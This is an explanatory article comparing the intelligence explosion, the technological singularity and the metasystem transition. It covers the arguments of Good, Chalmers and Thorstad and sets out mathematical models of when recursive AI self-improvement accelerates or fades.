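# Intelligence explosion, singularity and metasystem transition: three accounts of runaway growth in intelligence

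## Three accounts of runaway growth in intelligence

The intelligence explosion, the technological singularity and the metasystem transition are three accounts of how intelligence could speed up its own growth. Mathematicians, a science-fiction writer, an inventor and a Soviet computer scientist developed them over roughly half a century, starting in the 1950s. The accounts overlap, and many people use "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" interchangeably. AISafety.info, a site with introductory articles on AI safety, warns that different writers have used such terms to mean different things. The accounts also differ in substance, over what grows and what drives the growth.

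An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in the ability of machines because AI systems build better AI systems. Growth speeds up because designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that is good enough at it can help build its own successor. This loop is now called recursive self-improvement. The British mathematician Irving John Good named the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* dates to 1965. Good had described the process without the name in 1959, according to the timeline in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*, and in 1951 Alan Turing had already expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long. Little of Good's 1965 paper is about the explosion. It opens with the claim that human survival depends on building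 an ultraintelligent machine early, and most of it discusses how brains and machines might store meaning.

A technological singularity is a supposed point in history at which change becomes too fast to follow, or beyond which prediction fails. In this account, the pace of change grows, and authors differ on the cause. The word entered the discussion through an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, in which Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The phrase is Ulam's paraphrase of the conversation, and he gave no mechanism. The novelist Vernor Vinge proposed one at a symposium in March 1993 that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that once minds greater than human ones drive progress, progress will include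 making still greater minds, at ever shorter intervals. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005, looked to technology more broadly. According to *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, more than a century of computing hardware led him to expect each technology to give way to another that doubles in performance in less time.

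A metasystem transition joins many systems under a new level of control, so that they act as one. The standard example is single cells joining into an animal. Each transition adds a level of control, and the number of units under the new level then tends to grow. Principia Cybernetica (1996), an online philosophical project built around the idea, notes that organisms came to contain more and more cells once cells could cooperate. The concept comes from *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977) by Valentin Turchin, a leading Soviet computer specialist. A Soviet publisher had accepted the book, but publication stopped after Turchin drew criticism on other grounds, and it first appeared in New York, in English.

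In Turchin's account, the driver for most of biological history is ordinary natural selection, which does not obviously accelerate. But he also describes a self-reinforcing process in which people make a tool, then a tool for making that tool, then a tool for improving the toolmaking tool. *From Step to Step* compares this to a child on a giant staircase who for years cannot climb even the lowest step but, once she can, is able to climb them all. On this view, industry grew out of one method that people could apply again to its own results.

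### Feedback that runs away and feedback that does not

All three accounts need feedback. Turchin introduces the idea in *The Initial Stages of Evolution* with the simplest diagram, in which the state of A affects B, and the new state of B then affects A. Feedback is positive when a change in A returns through the loop and pushes A further in the same direction. Savings that earn interest are a familiar example, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses similar language when he calls the intelligence explosion "cognitive reinvestment".

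Positive feedback does not always lead to runaway growth. Suppose an improvement of one unit in an AI system helps its designers find a further half unit, which helps them find a further quarter, and so on. The feedback is positive on every round, but the total, 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never passes 2. In general, if each improvement is *r* times the one before and *r* is less than 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − *r*) times the first improvement. When *r* is 0.9, for example, the total approaches ten times the first improvement. When *r* is exactly 1, every round adds the same amount. The improvements grow from round to round only when *r* is greater than 1. If *r* is 1.5, for example, the first three are 1, 1.5 and 2.25.

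The return can also change along the way. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, the howl grows for a moment and then levels off because the amplifier has limited power. Vinge was confident of a runaway but described how it might fail in a similar way. He wrote that if engineers could not automate the design work behind better hardware, performance curves would begin to flatten in the early 2000s, and the world would have very powerful machines but no way to improve them further.

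So a feedback loop is not enough to show that growth in intelligence will run away. That also depends on how much improvement each round produces, whether later rounds produce as much, and how long each round takes.

### The shapes of growth

Growth is linear when a quantity gains the same amount in each period, as in 1, 3, 5, 7, 9. It is exponential when the quantity is multiplied by the same factor in each period, as in 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, so it always takes the same time to double.

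Super-exponential growth eventually overtakes every exponential. For example, 2^(*t*²) equals 1, 2, 16, 512 and 65,536 for *t* = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. With *t* in years, it overtakes even an exponential that starts at 1 and multiplies by a thousand every year, and does so just before year ten. However, 2^(*t*²) is still finite at every date.

A quantity that grows hyperbolically passes any given number before a fixed date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. For example, 1/(10 − *t*), with *t* in years, starts at 0.1 and grows slowly at first. It reaches 1 at *t* = 9, 10 at *t* = 9.9, and 100 at *t* = 9.99. At *t* = 10 the formula divides by zero and has no value. The quantity takes five years to grow from 0.1 to 0.2, two and a half more to reach 0.4, and another one and a quarter to reach 0.8. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit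 into ten years.

Exponential and hyperbolic growth differ in the strength of their feedback. In exponential growth, a quantity increases at a rate proportional to its size. The rate for 1/(10 − *t*) is proportional to the square of its size, so a doubling makes it grow four times as fast. This can happen when two things speed each other up. *Modeling of Biological and Social Phases of Big History* explains hyperbolic growth in world population by such feedback between the number of people and the state of their technology.

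A made-up example shows how one loop can produce very different growth curves. In it, every generation of AI systems is twice as capable as the last, and only the generation time (the time from one system to its successor) varies.

| Generation | Ability | Year of arrival if each generation takes twice as long as the last | Year of arrival if each takes one year | Year of arrival if each takes half as long as the last |
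|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 4 | 1.875 |
| Shape | | Linear (*t* + 1) | Exponential (2^*t*) | Hyperbolic (2/(2 − *t*)) |

The machines improve by the same factor at every step in all three columns. If successors get harder to build at the rate in the third column, intelligence grows linearly. If each system halves the time needed to build the next, the formula breaks down at the end of year two.

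A finite-time singularity is a point at which the value given by an equation becomes infinite. No real quantity can do this, so something the equation leaves out must interrupt the growth before then. In *The Singularity in Big History*, Korotayev and LePoire report a simple formula that fits the accelerating sequence of major events since the birth of the galaxy and has its singularity at about 2029. They do not expect the acceleration to continue until then, and think it more reasonable to treat the date as a turning point after which change slows down. An intelligence explosion does not require hyperbolic growth. AISafety.info points out that recursive self-improvement could be gradual, at least at first.

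Writers often don't distinguish these shapes carefully. Vinge called the singularity an "exponential runaway", although an exponential has no special date at which anything breaks down. The shapes are hard to tell apart early on. An exponential that begins at 0.1 and grows by 11.1 per cent a year reaches 0.123 after two years, while the hyperbola 1/(10 − *t*) reaches 0.125. After nine years, the exponential is at about 0.26 and the hyperbola is at 1. A short run of data, especially noisy data, may fit both.

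### Control, and control of control

The metasystem transition depends more on a technical sense of "control" than on growth curves. In cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, control means keeping to a goal by actively compensating for disturbances. *Cybernetics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (Heylighen and Joslyn, 2001) gives a similar definition.

If someone opens a window and the room cools to 18 degrees, a thermostat set to 20 switches the heating on until the temperature is back at 20. Principia Cybernetica's *Control* calls the set temperature the goal, the sensor reading the perception, switching the heating the action and the open window the disturbance. The feedback is negative because it shrinks the difference between the room's temperature and the goal, whereas positive feedback would enlarge it. The thermostat changes the state of the room,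 but the room affects the thermostat only through the sensor reading.

When the person who sets the thermostat gets a high heating bill, she turns the dial down to 18. The thermostat still controls the room, but she controls the thermostat, with her own goal (a bearable bill) and her own source of information. Principia Cybernetica's *The Metasystem Transition* puts this in a formula: if A is the activity at the top level of a system, a transition adds a new activity, A′, which is controlling A. A transition usually involves many copies of the lower system, as when a caretaker runs forty thermostats from one schedule, but the definition allows a single one.

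In this example, the new level of control lets the heating follow a changing goal, which it could not do before, but it does not produce runaway growth. Growth accelerates only if a new level of control makes the next one easier to add, as in Turchin's account of tools.

### More and less abstract accounts

One account is more abstract than another when it specifies fewer parts of the thing it describes. It then covers more cases but rules out less about each one. Three statements about the same house illustrate this. "The boiler in the cellar lights whenever the hall falls below 20 degrees" is false if the hall is at 17 and the boiler is cold. "The heating keeps the house near a chosen temperature" would still be true in that case if an electric heater had been keeping the house warm instead. "Some system here keeps some quantity near a goal" is true of the house, its refrigerator and the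 people in it, and would be false only of a very unusual house.

Cyberneticists deliberately work with abstract descriptions. Turchin explains that they may describe a system in a few large blocks or in fine detail, and that they treat two physically different things as identical if their parts connect in the same way at the chosen level of detail. The same reasoning can then apply to a radar circuit, a computer program and a nervous system. IEEE's *Cybernetics* uses a thermostat, a reflex and a company's decision-making as examples. Turchin worked at this level of abstraction because, he argued, principles that hold for both biological evolution and the growth of science need equally general concepts.

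The intelligence explosion is the most concrete of the three accounts. It involves AI systems, the work of designing them and their successors, and does not help explain the origin of animals. The singularity, in its barest form, requires only a quantity and a curve describing its growth, which is why people have applied it to microchips, populations and the history of the cosmos. The metasystem transition requires systems, copies of them and control over them. The examples on Principia Cybernetica's page include multicellular life, conscripts forming an army, and the translator that turns Fortran, an early programming language, into machine instructions.

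In his foreword to Turchin's book, Loren Graham of Columbia University predicted that critics would ask whether readers could clearly understand its key terms, including "metasystem transition", from the text.

One criticism of the accounts is that they are too abstract to test. If almost any course of events would fit them, none can count for or against them. Another is that they are too abstract to guide decisions, because a government or company could accept them in full and still have no reason to choose one policy over another. Defenders dispute both criticisms. Heylighen and Joslyn (1995), in *Towards a Theory of Meta-System Transitions*, hold that the theory can help people anticipate the next level of organisation, and Korotayev and LePoire hope that studying long trends will help to guide decisions by identifying options and their possible consequences. The two criticisms are also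 independent. Vinge's 1993 claim that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030 can be proved wrong, but a reader who believed it at the time would still have had to work out separately what to do about it.

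## Intelligence explosion: machines that design better machines

Good needed only three sentences for his argument. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity, and then pointed out that designing machines is one of those activities. In steps, the argument runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities.
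2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any human can.
4. So if anyone builds one, an intelligence explosion will follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, but step 4, which Good thought was beyond question, needs a further premise. People built the first ultraintelligent machine, so a machine that designs better than people can build something better than itself. The same reasoning gives a third machine better than the second, and so on without end. But improvements can go on for ever and still add up to very little. The missing premise is that each gain in design ability makes the next gain at least as large in percentage terms and no slower to arrive.

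He seems to have taken this for granted. In the paper's abstract, Good wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, and he did not suggest that the task might get harder and harder. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) also treats the repetition as implicit in Good's argument. John von Neumann had been more careful in the late 1940s. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), he held that machines below some critical level of complexity can only build machines simpler than themselves, while above it the process can become "explosive". He never managed to define this complexity.

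### From human-level AI to superintelligence

The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument is then:

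1. AI will exist within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. So AI++ will exist within centuries, give or take.

Each line of the argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision by people or the machines not to continue. Chalmers excludes some obstacles to an explosion, because counting them all as defeaters would make the conclusion true almost by definition. If machines turn out to be unable to design much better machines, for example, the argument is wrong.

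Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce something similar, and that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate. The second, his extension premise, depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible. Nor is brain emulation, since a more exact copy of a brain is no cleverer than the brain. But programs and learning algorithms nearly always have room for improvement. The extension premise only requires systems slightly more intelligent than humans.

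The third premise accounts for most of the increase in intelligence. Chalmers supports it with the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose the first AI+ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its creator. If the thesis is true, it can design a system 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on, so that 49 such generations multiply intelligence by more than a hundred. If the gains are instead 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5, and keep halving, intelligence never gets even 22 per cent above where it started. Chalmers regards these diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle within the argument itself. However, his argument only requires the thesis to hold for one kind of machine, over perhaps a hundred generations.

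So the proportionality thesis states the step that Good left out. Chalmers gives weak evidence for it. He argues that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, which answers 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers called the thesis the key issue and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on it.

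Chalmers's reply also includes a parody he heard from a teacher in Berkeley. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". This argument has the same form as Good's, but hardly anyone would accept it. Chalmers points out that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and that the limits of the brain may bring diminishing returns. A defender of the intelligence explosion therefore has to show that machine design differs from teaching in these respects.

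### Four hard cases

A machine that surpasses everyone at medicine, law and mathematics but is mediocre at designing machines is not a counterexample to Good's argument, because his definition requires superiority at every intellectual activity. It might well count as AI+, however, since a machine can score high on overall intelligence despite one weakness, and then the proportionality thesis fails for it. Chalmers avoids this problem in a version of his argument that doesn't refer to intelligence. This version requires a capacity G, perhaps programming ability, such that systems with more G are at least proportionately better at creating systems with G. It also requires a capacity H that people care about and that rises with G. An explosion in G would then produce one in H, but the machine in this example has little G and so would not start one.

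The opposite machine, brilliant at AI design and poor at everything else, could start an explosion confined to AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a real possibility that AI systems will get rapidly better at the narrow task of optimising AI research but hardly better at work of wider economic value. Chalmers offers a partial answer. A machine that is a poor doctor may still be able to design one that is a good doctor, so G only has to correlate with the ability to build systems that have H. He admits that nobody knows how strongly such abilities correlate.

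A machine might improve only its speed. If computers double in speed after every two years of design work, and the designers run on those computers, each doubling takes half as long as the last and all of them fit into four years. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, made an argument of this kind in 1985. Chalmers calls it a speed explosion and distinguishes it from the intelligence explosion, because he doesn't count greater speed alone as greater intelligence.

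Speed and intelligence are hard to separate in practice. A chess program that runs a thousand times faster can play the same mediocre game in less time, or it can use the time to search deeper and play a better one. Chalmers himself relies on speed in his reply to critics, suggesting that a being able to do the Manhattan Project's five years of work in one second would be many levels beyond us even if it used no new ideas. Ord notes that several recent models of self-improvement are about efficiency, since they describe AI systems that get more research out of each unit of computing power. In his view such models give a lower bound, because the systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

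A third machine keeps only changes to itself that raise its score on some test. Zhang and colleagues find that most self-improving systems soon stop getting better. In one method, a language model criticises and rewrites its own answers, and the gains level off after a few rounds. Without an outside check on what is correct, the rewriting often makes the answers worse. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code, depends on tests that people supply. Zhang and colleagues call self-improvement weak when a system gets better at its tasks within a fixed framework, and strong when it gets better at improving itself. They think no deployed system has convincingly achieved the strong kind.

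Much of this evidence comes from experiments in 2023 and 2024, so it is a poor guide to what newer models can do. The difficulty applies to any model, though. If the test measures something other than design ability, a machine can keep improving at the test without getting better at building a successor. The difficulty is smaller when what matters is easy to measure, such as the amount of computing needed to train a model to a given standard.

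The last case is a research team of humans and AI, which is how AI systems get built. Good compared his machine with the cleverest single person, but large numbers of people design AI systems. A machine that is a little better than the best of them contributes about as much as one more excellent researcher, and does not outdo the whole field unless it can run in many copies or at great speed. However, the loop can start long before any machine is ultraintelligent. Chalmers allows in principle for one that begins with systems below the human level. The work that people keep limits how much faster the team can become. If people still do a fifth of the original work at their old pace, the team can never be more than five times as fast, however good its AI systems become.

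### Thorstad's objections and the replies to them

The philosopher David Thorstad gave the proportionality thesis the attention Chalmers had wanted for it. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He objects to the claim that machine intelligence will accelerate, and keep accelerating, until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. He finds this claim extraordinary, so he thinks its defenders need very strong evidence.

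Thorstad's first objection is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive, and chips kept improving at the same pace only because companies put in far more labour and capital. Thorstad argues that AIs doing research would face the same difficulty, because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them.

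The best reply comes from the kind of model that Ord examines, in which ideas get harder to find but AI systems do the research, so every improvement also adds to the supply of research labour. If that supply grows faster than the difficulty, progress speeds up (the next section gives the equations). The chip industry had to bring in its extra researchers from outside, but AI progress could produce its own. Thorstad knows that defenders build diminishing returns into their models, and replies that even a small rate of decline becomes large over many cycles. The existence of diminishing returns therefore doesn't settle the question for either side. The answer depends on how fast research labour grows and how fast ideas get harder to find, and both rates have to be measured.

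Thorstad's next objection generalises the problem with the research team. The slowest part of a process limits its overall speed, so if nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest can't be sped up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. He expects hardware to be a bottleneck, because mines, factories and power supplies take time to build. Software may be one too, if today's algorithms are already close to the best possible.

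The software part of this argument looks weak. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The algorithms of 2019 were clearly far from the limit, though this doesn't show how much room is left. The best reply to the hardware part is that more capable AI could raise economic output, which would pay for more computing power and data. But that loop is much slower, and Cunningham and colleagues list human labour, computing power and data as inputs that could hold progress back, so Thorstad's point about factories still holds.

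He also expects physical limits to slow progress. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so they cannot keep shrinking for long. Chalmers would agree that limits exist, but sees little reason to think that the human brain is close to them. It would be a strange coincidence if evolution had recently arrived at the most intelligent system that physics permits. Physical limits mean that an explosion must end somewhere, but it may end far above human intelligence.

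A more unusual objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources put into it. Thorstad cites Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. He adds that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown at the same rate, computers would now be about 33 million times as intelligent as in 1972, which few people believe.

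But whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. On the usual chess scale, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. Chalmers similarly conceded that if his own argument works on an ordinary scale, it will almost certainly fail on a logarithmic one. The chess results are therefore weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, but a defender still has to say what quantity would explode and why it would matter. The obvious candidate is the ability to design AI systems, which chess ratings don't measure.

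Thorstad is most convincing when he criticizes the inference from past growth. Chalmers's example of Turing is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. It also conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that if computers had doubled in capacity every eighteen months with roughly constant effort, improvement must have become easier as they got better. But the figures on chip research show that effort was not constant.

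Even a real trend may not last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 implied that it would be infinite by 2026. Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Ord replies to such examples that a model only has to be right over a limited range. A curve that heads for infinity may describe growth very well across many orders of magnitude before it breaks down, just as an exponential can describe the early growth of a population that later runs out of food.

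This is a good defence of using such curves, but it doesn't meet Thorstad's main demand. To expect superintelligence from an intelligence explosion, one needs some reason to think that growth keeps accelerating that far, and Turing's computer and the history of chips don't provide one.

### Strong and weak definitions

Some of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a finite-time singularity, in which AI capabilities "go to infinity in finite time". Chalmers's weaker definition requires only that intelligence rise rapidly to superintelligence as each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. Ord defines a different term, recursive self-improvement, broadly enough to include cases in which humans still do almost all the work and cases in which the gains soon fizzle out.

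Cunningham and colleagues also define self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. The table applies these definitions to four possible courses of AI progress.

| Course of AI progress | Recursive self-improvement (broad) | Self-sustaining acceleration | Intelligence explosion (weak) | Intelligence explosion (strong) |
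|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps to build its successors, but the gains soon shrink to nothing | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI designs its successors, and intelligence grows exponentially, reaching AI++ in twenty years | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| With outside inputs fixed, AI speeds up its own progress, soon passes AI++ and then levels off | Yes | Yes, until it levels off | Yes | No |
| With outside inputs fixed, AI speeds up its own progress so much that its ability passes every number before a fixed date | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

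Under the strong definition, no intelligence explosion can happen, since no real quantity can become infinite. The definition is useful for sorting equations, but proving such an explosion impossible does not rule out the outcome in the third row of the table, where machines end up far beyond human intelligence.

Whether recursive self-improvement has already begun also depends on the definition. It has begun in Ord's sense, since AI systems already help write the code for new ones, but this alone doesn't show whether the gains will grow or die away. Cunningham and colleagues mention a narrower definition by Favaro and Clark, which requires a technology to have fully automated its own improvement. A research team that still relies on people doesn't meet it. Full automation would not guarantee an explosion even in the weak sense. Cunningham and colleagues reject Good's "unquestionably" because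 machines could take over all the research and still find each improvement harder than the last.

Thorstad's objections are also weaker against modest claims than against the claim that growth will accelerate through many orders of magnitude. He accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only slightly beyond current knowledge. Someone could therefore agree with all his objections and still expect AI systems to bring about a brief, steep rise in the ability of their successors.

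## When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

Most recent models of recursive self-improvement start from one short equation. If *A* is a measure of an AI system's ability, and d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which it rises, then

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

The constant *k* sets the pace, and the exponent *r* (not the ratio of one improvement to the last) sets the strength of the feedback. When *r* is 0, ability has no effect on the speed of progress, and growth is linear. When *r* is 1, doubling *A* doubles the speed, so growth is exponential. When *r* is below 1, doubling *A* less than doubles the speed, and the percentage growth rate falls as ability rises. When it is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising and the equation has a finite-time singularity.

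Small differences in *r* have little effect at first but a large effect later. In this table, *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 1 per year.

| Years | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

When *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the one before. Ability never stops growing, but by year five its growth rate has halved. When *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes about 13 per cent less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into five years.

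The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised that an exponent only slightly above 1 is enough to produce a singularity. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) writes the exponent as (*n* + 1)/*n* and finds that, with the starting values used here, *A* becomes infinite at *t* = *n*. An exponent of 1.2 gives a singularity after five years, and an exponent of 1.01 gives one after a hundred. A singularity that distant has little practical meaning, because *A* would pass 10^30 by year fifty and some limit would surely have interrupted the growth before then.

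### When AI supplies the researchers

What determines *r*? Recent models take their answer from the economist Charles Jones, who in 1995 proposed this equation for the growth of technology:

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* *A*^(1 − *β*)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is the productivity of each. The exponent *λ* is at most 1, and is lower the more researchers duplicate work and have to coordinate. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.6, they make progress only about one and a half times as fast. The exponent *β* is positive and describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, every doubling of *A* cuts the percentage growth rate by about 24 per cent.

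With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on *A* is 1 − *β*, which is less than 1, so growth fades. Jones attributed the steady growth of real economies to a growing number of researchers. Better technology supported a larger population, which kept technology growing.

AI could supply the extra researchers much more directly. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computing power, *C*, and let *A* stand for the efficiency of their software. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* = *CA*. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

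d*A*/d*t* = *δC*^*λ* *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

So *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*, and progress accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β*. With *λ* at 0.6 and *β* at 0.4, *r* is 1.2. If *β* is 0.8 instead, *r* is 0.8 and progress fades. A larger stock of chips makes progress faster in both cases but doesn't change *r*.

The condition that *λ* is greater than *β* makes precise the reply to Thorstad that AI progress can produce its own researchers.

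Cunningham and colleagues express the condition in elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1 per cent, and in the simple equation *r* is the elasticity of progress with respect to *A*. They don't assume that a gain in efficiency produces an equal gain in research labour. Suppose a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises AI ability by 0.5 per cent, and a 1 per cent gain in ability speeds up research by 0.8 per cent. The loop through AI then contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the direct effect of existing ideas on new ones (Jones's 1 − *β*) is 0.5, the total is 0.9, which is below the threshold of 1, so progress fades. Because the elasticities in the loop are multiplied, a low value for any one of them reduces the loop's whole contribution. The real values are hard to measure, and published estimates fall on both sides of the threshold.

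Since *A* here is efficiency, the equation describes a growing number of AI researchers of the same quality. Ord suggests calling this a labour explosion, and points out that nobody has yet properly modelled growth in intelligence itself. He thinks models of a labour explosion give a lower bound, which seems right for the speed of research. But he also doubts that unlimited computing power would let today's kinds of system excel at work that a program cannot easily check. These systems could therefore still be worse than people at some tasks after a singularity in efficiency.

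Moravec (1999) had found a similar threshold in a different way. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* first assumes that computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed and that each addition to knowledge multiplies that speed, which leads to a singularity. Moravec thought this too optimistic, since new discoveries often make old ones obsolete, so he tried weaker assumptions. He found that growth is exponential if computing power rises only in proportion to knowledge, but that a singularity still occurs if computing power rises with the square of knowledge.

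In *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hanson (1999) quotes Hal Finney's objection that knowledge is unlikely to keep growing in proportion to computing power, because of diminishing returns and the difficulty of coordinating ever more computers and people. Jones's *β* and *λ* represent these two effects. Both effects make a singularity harder to reach, but they rule it out only if they are large enough.

### Faster than exponential without a singularity

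In the power-law equation, anything faster than exponential growth has a singularity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. He replaces *kA*^*r* with a general function *f*(*A*), which has to stay positive so that ability keeps rising. At level *A*, a small gain d*A* takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*). Adding up these times from the starting level *A*₀ to infinity gives

*t** = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), from *A*₀ to ∞

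If this total time is finite, growth has a singularity at *t**. Otherwise, ability never becomes infinite. For *f*(*A*) = *A*² and a starting ability of 1, the total is one year. For *f*(*A*) = *A*, every doubling takes about 0.69 years, so the total over infinitely many doublings is infinite.

The function *A* log *A* lies between these cases. Starting from 2, the first four doublings take about 0.69, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22 years, and later the *n*th doubling takes roughly 1/*n* of a year. Each doubling is quicker than the last, but the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without limit, so ability stays finite at every date. It reaches 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three.

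AI research might follow such a function if each AI researcher contributed slightly more when there were more of them to learn from. If *A* is the number of researchers and each contributes in proportion to log *A*, their total contribution is proportional to *A* log *A*. Kurzweil also preferred this form. But the range of such functions is narrow. Moravec found that squaring the logarithm in a very similar equation restores the singularity, and Ord concedes that a little crowding among researchers, or a little extra difficulty in finding ideas, could push growth out of this range.

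### Generation time

The time each improvement takes to have an effect also matters. In the continuous equation, a discovery helps with further research immediately. In practice, developers may have to train a new model before the AI systems doing their research get any better, so ability rises in steps. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also builds in steps. Ord notes that if the two were 30 metres apart, the volume would rise about every tenth of a second.

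Suppose that in each step a system of ability *A* builds one of ability *A* + *A*². Starting from 2, the sequence is 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, and the number of digits roughly doubles with each step. If each step takes a year, ability passes three million after four years. The continuous version, d*A*/d*t* = *A*², also starting from 2, has the solution 1/(0.5 − *t*) and becomes infinite after half a year, when the system that improves in steps is still at 2.

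If every step of self-improvement takes the same amount of time, intelligence remains finite at any given date, no matter how quickly the gains grow from one step to the next. Only finitely many steps fit in before that date, and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if the steps get shorter but never shorter than some minimum.

A singularity therefore needs the generation time to shrink towards zero. It also has to shrink fast enough. Let *T*ₙ be the length of the *n*th loop and Δ*A*ₙ the amount it adds to ability. Ord's theorem is that *A* has a finite-time singularity if and only if

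*T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … is finite, and Δ*A*₁ + Δ*A*₂ + Δ*A*₃ + … grows to infinity.

Infinitely many loops have to fit into a finite time, and together they have to raise ability past any finite level. Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for missing the other.

Solomonoff's speed explosion, in its simple form, meets both conditions because the doublings take 2, 1, ½ … years, which add up to four, and can continue without limit. A singularity doesn't require the speed to double each time. If the *n*th generation of machines is *n*² times as fast as the first, the loops take 1, ¼, ⅑ … of the original time, which also has a finite sum. If it is only *n* times as fast, the loops take 1, ½, ⅓ … of the original time, which has no finite sum, so there is no singularity.

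Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years while human computer scientists do the work, and falls faster as money buys machines to work alongside them. If one year's spending, at the starting price, would buy machines equal to the whole community of computer scientists, the model reaches infinity in less than five years. At a tenth of that spending it takes about eleven years, and at a hundredth it takes between 21 and 22. The date is not very sensitive to spending because most of the growth comes near the end, when computing is cheap.

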